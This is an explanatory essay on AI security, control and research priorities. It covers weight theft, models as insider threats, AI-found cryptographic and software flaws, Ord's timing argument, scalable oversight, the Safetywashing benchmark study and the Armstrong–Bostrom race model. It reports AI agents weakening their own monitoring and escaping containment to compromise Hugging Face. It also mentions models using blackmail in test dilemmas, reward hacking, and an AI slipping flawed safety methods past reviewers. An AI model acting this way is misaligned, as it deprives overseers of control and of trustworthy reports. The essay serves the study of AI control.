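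The gap would matter far more if progress sped up as much as Christiano fears. He thinks six months of fully automated research could bring more algorithmic progress than the field has made since the transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared nearly a decade ago. A model six months behind would then lack roughly as much progress as the field made in that decade. But security against theft would not preserve the lead if the leading developer published its model's weights. Anyone who accepts Christiano's argument should therefore also oppose the open release of the most capable models, at least until researchers know how to make them safe.

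A pause would also use up some of the lead it is meant to protect. A developer that is six months ahead could pause for three months to improve security and still be three months ahead. If it paused until it reached SL5 in 2028 or 2029, it would lose its lead unless its rivals paused too. A pause is therefore most attractive for improvements that take weeks or months, such as reducing the number of people with access to the weights. Longer projects, such as new buildings and chips, can go ahead alongside research, and the SL5 Task Force wants companies to begin them now. Christiano makes a good case for improving security sooner, but his case for stopping research in the meantime depends much more on his forecast.

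### The model as an insider

Satya Nadella compares advanced models to powerful insiders, which fits well with how security engineers already think. RAND's security levels cover insider threats only from SL3 upwards. A company at SL2 is not prepared for a disloyal employee, so on Nadella's view it should not give a model an employee's access.

Thiergart and colleagues also treat a misaligned model as an insider threat, because it might sabotage research or copy itself out of the company. They expect defences against states to cover much of this threat, and their first draft includes no measures aimed specifically at misaligned models. A limit on outgoing data, for example, works the same way whether a spy or the model is sending the weights. The draft would also have AI models run research experiments in confined environments, away from the areas that hold the weights.

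The comparison with employees is imperfect, and some of the differences favour the company. A company can put a model through thousands of simulated temptations and record everything it does, which no company could do with its staff. The results are less reliable if the model recognises the tests. But references, interviews and the threat of prison do little to make a model trustworthy. Companies often require two people to approve a dangerous step because it is unlikely that both are corrupt. Approval from two copies of one model offers much less protection, since any flaw in one is also in the other.

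A company can keep an untrustworthy employee away from a model's weights, but the model itself can only run on computers that hold them. Nadella's demand that an authorised person always be able to stop a model mid-task therefore requires a stopping mechanism that the model cannot alter. The OpenAI agents that weakened their own monitoring are a reason not to assume that a model will be unable to alter it.

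Containment suits some uses much better than others. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company close to automating its own AI research, where a model could do valuable work without internet access. An agent that books travel or answers email can't do its job without it. Containment can also fail in research. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its work on new models after its agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

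### Whether AI favours defenders

The 2015 agenda left open whether AI would help attackers or defenders more. Russell and colleagues thought defenders' apparent advantage in cryptography might be a reason to pursue defensive research wholeheartedly.

The usual argument for the defender's advantage is that a longer key adds little work for the defender, while each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. At a trillion tries a second, trying every 64-bit key takes about seven months, and trying every 128-bit key takes about ten billion billion years. But this protects the defender only if the attacker has no method much better than trying keys.

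In July 2026 Anthropic announced that its researchers had used Claude Mythos Preview to find a better attack on HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. HAWK was designed to withstand quantum computers and had survived years of expert review. *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the attack took 60 hours to find and cost about $100,000. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (2026) that it roughly halves the scheme's bits of security. For a scheme with 128 bits, halving them would cut the time needed to break it from ten billion billion years to seven months.

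The result is less alarming than it sounds, because defenders found the flaw before anyone was using HAWK. Doubling the key size could in theory repair it, but would reduce the efficiency that was HAWK's main attraction. Its designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Green is more concerned that the attack combined known tools in a new way and required no fundamentally new mathematics. Other schemes may have similar weaknesses, and many attackers could afford $100,000 to look for them.

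Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) also describes a better attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither discovery affected any system in use.

Later discoveries did concern cryptography in use. On 2 December, US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some current systems but posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The experts in Geller's *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not say which schemes were affected or how badly.

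The official post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers, do not share these weaknesses. The two companies plan to move their systems to them in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. US government agencies have until 2035 to finish the same move, with earlier deadlines for their most important systems. Even a quick move cannot protect the encrypted data that adversaries are already collecting in the hope of reading it later. The new standards may eventually be broken too. Some rely on mathematical structures called lattices, and Anthropic said that separate, theoretical results had lowered its long-term confidence in one family of lattices. In *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, Otto (2026) therefore considers the ability to switch algorithms a better measure of readiness than faith in any one algorithm.

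Flaws in ordinary software are a more immediate problem. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview could find and exploit vulnerabilities in almost every piece of software the company tried. New models have increased the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. At that rate, a team that used to receive 10 reports a month would now have more than 110 to fix. AI can help write the fixes, but people still have to test and install them. The evidence that discoveries have surged is much stronger than the evidence that repairs have kept pace.

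In the long run, better tools could still favour the defender. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, attackers and defenders each have a probability *p* of finding any given flaw, and defenders repair every flaw they find before anyone can exploit it. If their searches are independent, attackers will find, on average, 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*) flaws that defenders miss. This is 9 flaws when *p* is 10%, 25 at 50%, 9 at 90%, and about 1 at 99%. Under these assumptions, improving both sides' tools increases the number of exploitable flaws until *p* reaches 50%, then reduces it.

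The calculation changes if one side gets better tools first. If attackers find 90% of the flaws and defenders find only 10%, the attackers can expect to have 81 of every 100 flaws that nobody has repaired. Anthropic and OpenAI say they test unreleased models partly to give defenders time, and that they have tightened security around their most capable models. Anyone who stole such a model could use that time to search for the same flaws.

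## Why start before the systems exist

New buildings and chips for secure data centres take years, so companies that may need them have to begin before they are sure they will. Supporters of early research on control make a similar argument. They think there is a non-negligible chance that people will build AI more capable than themselves, and that a loss of control over it might be permanent. They also think that the necessary research takes time, which extra money and staff can only partly reduce, and that work done now will still apply to the systems people eventually build. The argument needs all four premises. For example, if people could recover from a loss of control, they could wait for one and learn from it.

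### Wiener on speed and understanding

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), made an early version of this argument in his 1960 paper *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He rejected the popular belief that people can always interfere with a machine because they made it. Programs that learned to play checkers could already beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice. Wiener allowed that people might eventually understand everything a machine does, but perhaps only long after it had finished its task. He argued that, to prevent disasters, people's understanding of their machines should develop in step with the machines' performance.

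The danger comes from how slowly humans react. A driver who sees a wall too late will hit it even if the brakes work. Wiener also gives the example of patients with locomotor ataxia, who may have healthy muscles but cannot stand up because they cannot feel the position of their limbs. An overseer with a working off-switch but no timely information has much the same problem. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions an hour and its overseers need two days to realise that something is wrong. By then it has taken 48,000 actions, and switching it off will not undo any of them.

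Wiener's argument does not depend on machines being more intelligent than people. He argued that our understanding of machines should keep pace with their performance, which is a weaker demand than starting decades ahead. His argument supports an early start only if understanding takes longer to develop than performance, and he thought it could take generations.

### The insurance argument

Russell and colleagues give little weight to forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, because experts have a poor record. Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the greatest nuclear physicist of his time, called nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In 1956 Richard Woolley, Britain's Astronomer Royal, dismissed interplanetary travel as "utter bilge". Russell and colleagues conclude that few researchers would argue with great confidence that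 the chance of advanced AI is negligible. They argue that a non-negligible chance is enough to justify a modest investment in research, just as a homeowner buys fire insurance without thinking a fire is likely.

Rutherford and Woolley were too pessimistic, but Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, was too optimistic when he predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. These errors still support the insurance argument, which requires only that nobody can rule the technology out.

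The comparison with insurance is also weak because an insurer pays after a fire whether or not anyone understands fires. Safety research is more like an untested sprinkler system, which is useful only if it works. If there is a 5% chance of disaster and the research would prevent one such disaster in ten, it removes half a percentage point of risk. The case for the research therefore requires both a non-negligible chance of advanced AI and a reasonable chance that the research will help.

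Since 2015, the premise that advanced AI could arrive has become the easiest to defend. In *The Problem* (2025), Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, including researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. Christiano's estimate of one in three within a year, if developers do not slow down, is higher than most. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, and fellow researcher Daniel Kokotajlo gives over 50%. Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040, yet the two agree that even his odds call for a serious plan.

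Some people who use AI every day see no sign of this. Patel's *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) responds to one of them. Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, but he accepts that current models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. That is a good reason to doubt the shortest forecasts, but it does not make their probability negligible. A homeowner with a 20% chance of a fire in about two years would take precautions.

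Permanence is harder to establish, because nobody has observed a permanent loss of control. Christiano told Patel that the risk of AI taking over or disempowering humanity in the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly more than 10% if developers go at full speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, paraphrases Christiano's view as a 50% chance of disaster if people press ahead as fast as they can. Bensinger and colleagues expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods. These are judgements, based on the same problems that make correction difficult in general: a stolen copy is out of reach, people may depend on a system too much to stop it, and the system may resist.

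### When to do which work

Someone who accepts the risk can still ask whether it is better to do the research now or later. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord considered this question in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014). An existential risk is one that threatens humanity's survival or its long-term potential. Ord identified five considerations, and only the first favours waiting.

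*Nearsightedness* is the difficulty of seeing distant problems clearly. Someone who works on a risk decades before it arrives may choose the wrong risk or the wrong approach, or do something that others would have done anyway. *Course setting* favours early work because a correction is worth more the sooner people make it. So does *self-improvement*, such as training or better organisation, because people can use the improvement for longer. *Growth* means using labour now to get more later. Ord thought that an early hour spent persuading others to join could produce a hundred hours of later work. *Serial depth* matters when each stage has to wait for the one before. A research programme with five such stages of two years each will take ten years however many people join.

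These considerations apply differently to theory and experiment. The theoretical project below is the 2015 attempt to make a system indifferent to its off-switch by compensating it for being shut down. The experimental project is a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

| Consideration | Favours | Indifference to the off-switch | Monitoring written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
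| Nearsightedness | Later | A serious problem; the formula needs explicit goals, which language models do not have | Less serious at first, but later models may write down less of their reasoning |
| Course setting | Earlier | Found that an obvious remedy fails, before anyone relied on it | Can reveal within months that a training method hides faults |
| Self-improvement | Earlier | Gives researchers exact concepts | Gives them tools and practice with real models |
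| Growth | Earlier | Attracts a few mathematicians and some academic respect | Attracts more people, because they can see the failures |
| Serial depth | Earlier | Probably large, since each result builds on earlier ones | Small; a team can run many experiments in a year |

In 2015 only the theoretical project could have started, because no model wrote out its reasoning in this way. The strongest reason to start it early was serial depth, the consideration Ord was least sure about. The examples he knew from business suggested a lead time of a couple of years at most. The empirical project could not start until suitable models existed, but researchers can now correct its course quickly. Ord would have predicted much of this. He thought specific research done in 2014 might be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction might be worth ten times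 as much.

In 2014 he therefore recommended a decade of mostly preparatory work, followed by more direct research. He made exceptions for early research that would show whether a risk was credible, attract academics or help to sustain a movement. His advice relied on a survey of 174 experts, whose median estimate for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040 (2050 among leading AI researchers), 25 to 35 years away. That decade is now over and many forecasts are much shorter, so his reasoning now supports direct research.

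Shorter forecasts also make serial depth matter more. Bensinger and colleagues point out that within one year, Go-playing programs went from never having won a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. If AI in general passes through the human range that fast, researchers will have little time to study systems capable enough to be informative but still easy to control. Language models have improved more slowly and less evenly, exceeding experts at some tasks for years while failing at others. Researchers have therefore had more time than Go would suggest, but they cannot count on this continuing.

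### Mars and learning from use

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu, made the best-known objection in 2015 when he said that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. The comparison implies that the problem is remote and that it is hard to do anything useful about it in advance. Ord calls this difficulty in acting early nearsightedness, and it was a reasonable objection to much of the detailed research possible at the time.

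However, overpopulation on Mars would come with plenty of warning. A colony of 100 people growing by 3% a year would need more than 300 years to reach a million. AI companies expect much faster progress and are trying to bring it about. Stuart Russell has replied to Ng that a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. Ng's objection is also weaker now that AI agents have broken into outside computers and interfered with their own monitoring. It still partly applies to research on systems very unlike today's.

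A more practical objection is that people make technology safe by using it. Investigators learn from each air crash, and manufacturers change their aircraft. OpenAI has similarly defended releasing its models gradually, arguing that society and developers learn from real use. Laboratory work alone would have missed many ways people misuse chatbots or chatbots mislead people.

Wiener expected militaries to use learning machines to decide when to launch missiles. A machine could not learn this from real wars, because the necessary experience "would probably see humanity already wiped out". It would have to train on war games instead. If the scoring differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might sacrifice the country's survival to win on points.

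People can notice, survive and repair most errors, and learning from use is the right approach to those. It still requires preparation, because someone has to build monitoring that detects failures and keep the ability to withdraw the system. For errors that would remove that ability, developers need another source of evidence before release.

### The 2015 list after language models

Critics can also object that researchers who wrote agendas before large language models had the wrong systems in mind. Much of the theory concerned agents that calculate which action best serves an explicit goal. A language model learns from text and then from feedback, and its developers cannot directly edit a goal inside it. Readers can check this objection against the long-term items in the 2015 paper.

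Russell and colleagues described several problems that developers now have. They expected sufficiently capable systems to manipulate their rewards, and reward hacking is now a routine problem in training. They asked how learned concepts would carry over to radically new situations, and noted that little work existed on this. Experiments on whether good behaviour generalises now study a very similar question. They also wanted secure test-beds for systems at different levels of capability. The misconfigured tests behind the 2026 Claude incidents suggest that the need was real and that nobody had fully met it.

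The methods have done less well. Companies do not mainly use inverse reinforcement learning to train language models, though its aim of inferring what people want remains in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method Christiano helped to invent at OpenAI, in which a model learns from people's judgements of its answers. Designs for utility functions that would lead a system to accept shutdown have had little visible effect on commercial models. The same is true of the 2015 proposal to study how far discounting future rewards would reduce a system's incentive to acquire resources, and of the work on how a system could prove that its successor reasons soundly, since developers train new models without any such proof.

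Formal verification may be a late success. Ron Minsky, who co-heads technology at the trading firm Jane Street, told Patel that such methods were not worth using until recently, but that coding agents have made them easier to apply and, by producing so much code, have made checking more important. Jane Street sponsors Patel's podcast and is hiring for this work, so it has an interest in the claim.

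On balance, the 2015 agenda was better at naming problems than at finding methods. Its list was so long that some entries would probably have looked prescient however AI had developed. Companies might also have discovered reward hacking in their own products and studied it without any agenda. But the objection does not justify a general dismissal. Mowshowitz observes that the world Christiano described in 2026 is remarkably close to the one he might have described in 2016, apart from the timing. The problems depended less on the type of system than the proposed solutions did.

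### Leaving the research to AI

The newest objection is that the research is necessary but people needn't do it now. Suppose 100 people would need five years to solve a problem, or 500 years of labour. Ten thousand copies of an equally able AI could supply the same labour in about 18 days. Ord had already mentioned better tools as a reason to wait, and an AI that can do research would be the most powerful such tool.

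Christiano's view of alignment relies on something similar. According to Patel's summary, he expects that fixing reward hacks and building better graders, the systems that score a model's work, will help for the next few generations of models. But he does not think any single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will find the solution during the intelligence explosion. One chapter of the interview compares this to building a plane in flight.

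Those odds are for single approaches, and a combination could do better. If three approaches each had a 40% chance of success and failed independently, the chance that at least one would succeed is 78%. If all three would fail for the same reason, such as a model that deceives its graders, the chance would still be 40%. Human researchers can improve the odds now by identifying which approaches share a weakness. Christiano also favours a pause, so he clearly does not see help from AI as a reason to relax.

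Delegating research to AI works best where people can check the result. AI agents have already beaten experienced researchers at reducing alignment faults that have public benchmarks, and a computer can check a formal proof regardless of who wrote it. No comparable test exists for the claim that a training method will keep a superintelligence honest. Evidence for it would come from weaker systems, and someone would have to judge whether it applies to stronger ones.

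Suppose 90% of the safety methods an AI proposes are sound. Reviewers accept 95% of the sound ones and catch half of the flawed ones, so about 5.5% of the methods they accept will be flawed. Now suppose the AI is untrustworthy and tends to produce the kinds of flaw that reviewers miss, so they catch only a tenth of the flawed methods. The flawed share of accepted methods rises to about 9.5%. Reviewers also accept 94.5% of all proposals instead of 90.5%, so the AI's work appears to have improved.

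This can happen even if the AI intends no harm. If its training rewarded work that graders liked, it may have learned to produce convincing arguments rather than correct ones.

One reply is that the first AI to do alignment research does not have to be perfectly trustworthy. People could oversee a system slightly more capable than today's, use it to help align a slightly better one, and continue in small steps. This is more plausible than trusting a superintelligence to align itself, but errors can accumulate. If each step had an independent 95% chance of preserving good behaviour, ten steps would all succeed only about 60% of the time. Researchers would need to detect and repair failures between steps.

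Research on *scalable oversight* looks for ways to supervise systems that are more capable than their supervisors. In a 2018 proposal by Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei, two AIs debate a question in front of a human judge. Suppose one AI makes an argument with 1,000 steps and the other can identify the one false step. The debaters could reach that step in about ten rounds by repeatedly halving the disputed section, and the judge would have to check only that step. The method fails if the judge cannot assess the final step, if the debaters collude, or if the opposing AI can tell that the argument is wrong but cannot find the mistake.

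Researchers disagree sharply about how much such methods could achieve. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records an August debate between Irving, now chief scientist of the organisation Resolution, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *The Problem*. Yudkowsky expects that neither current human institutions nor anything close to them could align superintelligence. Irving indicated that he strongly disagreed. If Yudkowsky is right, those institutions will also struggle to judge whether an AI's solution is correct. Work on oversight is among the most valuable things people can do before advanced AI systems exist if Irving is right, because it determines how much of the research AI later produces they can use.

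Future AI labour is a good reason to postpone some research, especially long searches for a method that a computer could easily test. But it doesn't justify postponing research on how to check the AI's work, because people would need that research before they could safely accept the help.

### How much AI speeds up its own development

The plan also depends on when and how suddenly AI becomes a capable researcher. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Christiano says his main short-term worry is that companies are automating AI development, which could rapidly increase the quantity and quality of the labour going into it. Google DeepMind has given conflicting accounts of how far this has gone.

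In October 2026, Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though parts of the work were becoming automated with people still involved. On 29 November, Google DeepMind's new chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, as a major factor in its growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports this alongside figures from the October report. AI wrote over 75% of production code, and the share of code changes with heavy AI involvement rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, but about 88% of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

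Research as a whole may have sped up very little despite those figures. Suppose coding takes up 30% of a research project and AI makes it ten times faster. The project then takes 73% as long as before, so it moves about 1.4 times as fast. Even instant coding would barely improve on that, because people would still have to choose experiments, wait for computers to run them and interpret the results. The time people spend guiding the AI reduces the gain further.

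Stephen Morris interviewed Kavukcuoglu for the Financial Times, and the newspaper Al Bayan published the interview in Arabic as *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها* (2026) ("DeepMind: our AI models improve themselves"). Kavukcuoglu credits self-improvement for both the recent leap in capabilities and the faster releases. He also says that the laboratory improved gradually, through investments it had chosen six or seven months earlier. He does not estimate how much of the progress came from self-improvement and how much from those investments.

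The statements could both be true if AI helped with important parts of the work without greatly shortening the work as a whole. "Self-improvement" is broad enough to include debugging a training program. The pace may also have changed after Google collected its October evidence, though four models released between 13 October and 18 November must have been in preparation for some time. The safety report deserves more weight because it assessed the question directly. But both statements come from an interested party. Google had reason to reassure readers of a safety report, and Kavukcuoglu had reason to impress investors, who had cut half a trillion dollars from the value of Google's parent company in one day in October because of its spending plans.

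If the October finding still holds, a company that leaves its safety research to AI is relying on help that is not yet available. If Kavukcuoglu's account is closer to the truth, that help may come soon, but so may the systems that people need to control. Safety research would keep up only if AI were about as good at it as at capability research. Capability researchers can often tell within days whether a change has raised a model's score, but nobody has an equally quick test of whether people could still correct a much more capable successor.

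## Putting safety research ahead of capability research

Capability research, whose main effect is to make AI systems able to do more, has an advantage over safety research because it gets fast feedback. People who want to offset that advantage may be making one of three easily confused claims: that safety research should grow, that it should grow faster than capability research, or that capability research should wait for it.

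Safety research can speed up, even by more than capability research does, and still finish too late. In a hypothetical case, safety researchers need 10 years at their present pace to learn how to control a certain kind of system, and capability researchers need 6 years to build it. If safety research becomes 50% faster, it takes 6.7 years and finishes about eight months after the system is built. If capability research also becomes 20% faster, the system is built after 5 years and safety research finishes 20 months late. Safety research is certain to finish first only if capability researchers wait for it.

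Hardly anyone objects to more safety research, and thousands of people signed the 2015 open letter, which called for little else. Delaying capability research is far more contentious, partly because delay has drawbacks too.

### Bostrom's principle

Bostrom's principle of differential technological development applies to technology in general. According to KIT's map of his book, the principle is to slow down dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce it.

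The principle is about the order in which technologies arrive, so it most directly supports the claim that safety research should grow faster than capability research. It also supports slowing capability research, but it sets no point at which developers must stop. In the hypothetical schedule, people could speed up safety research by 50%, slow capability research by 5%, and still finish the safety research four months too late.

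Anyone who applies the principle also has to decide which technologies are dangerous, and some are both dangerous and protective. Bostrom discusses ways of making people more intelligent, which might bring superintelligence sooner but might also make people better at solving the control problem. Someone has to estimate which effect is larger to know whether the principle favors slowing these methods down or speeding them up.

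### Telling the two kinds of research apart

This difficulty often arises in AI research. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) finds no clear boundary between safety and capability research. It gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which began as a safety technique but also made chatbots more useful. Capability gains can also improve safety, since a model that understands its instructions better will make fewer accidental mistakes. But the same gains make the model more dangerous if someone misuses it or if it has the wrong goals.

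Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, proposed judging research by measuring how much a method improves a safety goal, such as detecting unusual inputs, and how much it improves general capability, such as accuracy at recognising images. The method counts as differential progress if it improves safety relative to capability. A larger model that detects more unusual inputs only because it is more capable overall would not qualify, because safety has improved no more than it would have by default. Hendrycks and Mazeika call an unintended gain in general capability a "capabilities externality" and advise cautious researchers to keep it close to zero.

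Two years later, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, applied a similar idea to the benchmarks themselves. (Hendrycks and Mazeika were both among the contributors.) The title refers to the practice of presenting capability gains as progress on safety. Their method has three steps:

1. Collect the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
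2. Find the weighted combination of those scores on which the models differ most, known as the first principal component. It accounts for about 71% of the variation and serves as each model's capability score.
3. Rank the models by capability and by their score on a safety benchmark, and calculate how closely the two rankings agree (the Spearman correlation). The result is 100% if the order is the same and −100% if it is reversed.

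Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

| Benchmark | What a high score indicates | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts; oversight researchers use it | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
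| Calibration error | Stated confidence that matches accuracy | 20% |
| Three jailbreak tests | Resisting prompts designed to defeat safeguards | −28% to −43% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer a user prefers | −67% |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks | −81% to −88% |

Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks measured capability to a large extent, and that verbal arguments were a poor guide to which ones did. For example, two standard measures of calibration, calibration error and the Brier score, gave opposite results. If one model is right 90% of the time and another 60% of the time, and each states its confidence accurately, both have a calibration error of zero. On the Brier score, where lower is better, the first gets 0.09 and the second 0.24, because the Brier score also rewards being right. Its correlation with accuracy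 was 95.5%.

Ren and colleagues recommend that safety researchers concentrate on problems that persist or get worse as models grow, rather than those that larger models will solve anyway. This advice is sensible if the benchmark measures the right thing, but ETHICS tests whether a model can identify what is right, and models that could do so still used blackmail in fictional dilemmas. A correlation between capability and safety scores across models also doesn't show what causes it. The companies that trained the most capable models may also have done the most safety training, in which case the scores would rise together even if greater capability did nothing for safety.

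Since 2024, concern has shifted from how chatbots answer questions to what agents do, and the relationship between safety and capability is less regular in agents. Extrapolating from earlier models would not have predicted the sharp drop in sandbox violations between Claude Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2. A more capable model may also get a better safety score by recognising the benchmark, an effect that Ren and colleagues did not measure.

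Comparing different versions of one model avoids some of these problems. Kutasov and colleagues did this with Claude Sonnet 4, so a difference in the underlying model cannot explain their results. Ren and colleagues accept that such comparisons are useful but doubt the practice will last once a benchmark becomes popular, since a developer can raise its score more easily by releasing a better model.

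### Oversight as the hard case

Research on supervising stronger models with weaker ones is among the hardest to classify. People will need it to check the work of AI systems more capable than themselves, but Ren and colleagues regard much of it as mislabeled capability research. Scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions designed partly for oversight experiments, had a 78% correlation with capability. Ren and colleagues also complain that "scalable oversight" increasingly means giving models feedback on each step of a mathematical solution, which mostly makes them better at mathematics.

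Whether they are right about a particular method depends on how well it works against a model that is trying to deceive the reviewer. Suppose a weak model reviews code written by a stronger one. It catches 60 of 100 accidental bugs by itself, and 90 when two copies of the stronger model debate the code. That is useful, but a developer could train the stronger model on these better reviews to make it a better programmer. Now suppose the stronger model plants bugs deliberately and argues that they are harmless. If debate raises the number caught from 20 to 60, it has made the model much easier to control, but if the number rises only to 22, most of the benefit was to capability. A benchmark of science questions cannot distinguish these cases because it doesn't include a model that tries to deceive the reviewer.

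Oversight researchers could therefore test their methods against models that try to deceive, and report separately how much the same methods improve ordinary performance. That would answer the main criticism by Ren and colleagues, but it would not settle whether a method is good on balance, because there is no common measure for weighing catching more sabotage against building a stronger model. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) describes OpenAI's plan for automated researchers that would work under human supervision to advance both deep learning and alignment. The effect on safety would depend on how OpenAI divided the automated researchers' time between the two, which no benchmark of those researchers can measure.

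### Why developers underinvest

AI companies fund a lot of safety research, but they have more reason to fund some kinds than others. Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% were about improving human feedback, which also helps sell chatbots, and 24% were about interpreting how models work internally. None was mainly about controlling AI systems that might be misaligned, and none was about safety among several interacting AIs.

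The companies may have done such work without publishing it. Delaney and colleagues therefore also considered how reputation, regulatory compliance and usefulness might give companies incentives to do it. They expected these incentives to improve little for three neglected areas: safety among several AIs, systems that are safe by design, and deliberately misaligned models for testing remedies. They left control off that list, which looks right, since the incidents of 2026 gave companies strong reasons to improve their containers and monitors.

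Competition also gives developers a reason to underinvest in safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analyses a race between teams that each want to build the first advanced AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

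In one example, two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.1, each knows the other's capability, and *e* is 1. If the leader takes full precautions, its score is 0.5, and the rival can win by choosing any level of safety below 0.6. The leader therefore reduces its safety to 0.4, raising its score to 1.1. The rival could then match it only by taking no precautions, which would make a disaster certain. The leader wins, but its safety level of 0.4 leaves a 60% chance of disaster.

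Less enmity makes the same race safer. If *e* is 0.5, the leader can keep its safety at 0.8. The rival would have to cut its own safety to 0.4 to match the leader, and winning would then be worth 0.4 on average. Letting the leader win is worth just as much to the rival (0.8 × 0.5), so it has no reason to take the risk. The chance of disaster falls to 20%.

The overall risk also depends on the number of teams and what they know. These are the chances of disaster from the formulas by Armstrong and colleagues when μ is 2:

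| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous because each team is less exposed to the risk it creates. When nobody knows any team's capability, each team chooses *s* = μ/(*en*), where *n* is the number of teams, or full safety if the formula gives 1 or more. With two teams and *e* at 1, giving up one percentage point of safety raises a team's chance of winning by half a point. The extra risk matters only if the team wins, which happens half the time, so the expected loss equals the gain and both teams take full precautions. With five teams, each expects to win only a fifth of the time, so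 its expected loss from the extra risk is smaller, and all five reduce their safety to 0.4.

Information adds to the danger because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close has a reason to cut corners. The risk is lowest when teams do not even know their own capability. Adding teams can sometimes reduce the risk. If μ is 5, *e* is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 3% to about 1%, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

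Nobody has measured μ or *e* for AI companies, so the percentages are illustrations. The model also leaves out regulators, warnings from smaller accidents, and the possibility of repairing a system after the race. Its main lesson, which does not depend on the exact numbers, is that sensible teams can end up taking risks that none of them would choose alone.

In the model, safety means precautions rather than research, but it is easy to extend the model to include research that makes precautions slow teams down less. A discovery that halves the slowdown from each precaution has the same effect as doubling μ. With five teams, *e* at 1 and no information, the risk falls from 60% to 20%. A company that publishes such a discovery makes the whole race safer without gaining a lead, so it has less commercial reason to pay for the work than for something it can sell. This is a fairly good argument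 for governments and charities to fund safety research, and Delaney and colleagues make a similar one for the areas that companies neglect.

### Reasons to keep working at the frontier

One objection to holding capability back is that researchers learn what the real problems are by building capable systems. Experience supports this, since nobody in 2015 could have studied how a language model behaves when it recognises a test. Hendrycks and Mazeika replied in 2022 that safety researchers already had plenty of neglected problems to work on and could leave capability work to others. Leaving it to others is harder now for researchers outside the leading companies, which keep some of their strongest models to themselves. But outsiders can study a model if its developer gives them access, as Anthropic did for METR's investigation, and a developer that pauses can still examine its existing models.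 The objection shows why researchers need capable models to study, but it only weakly supports building the next generation before anyone has explained the faults of the current one.

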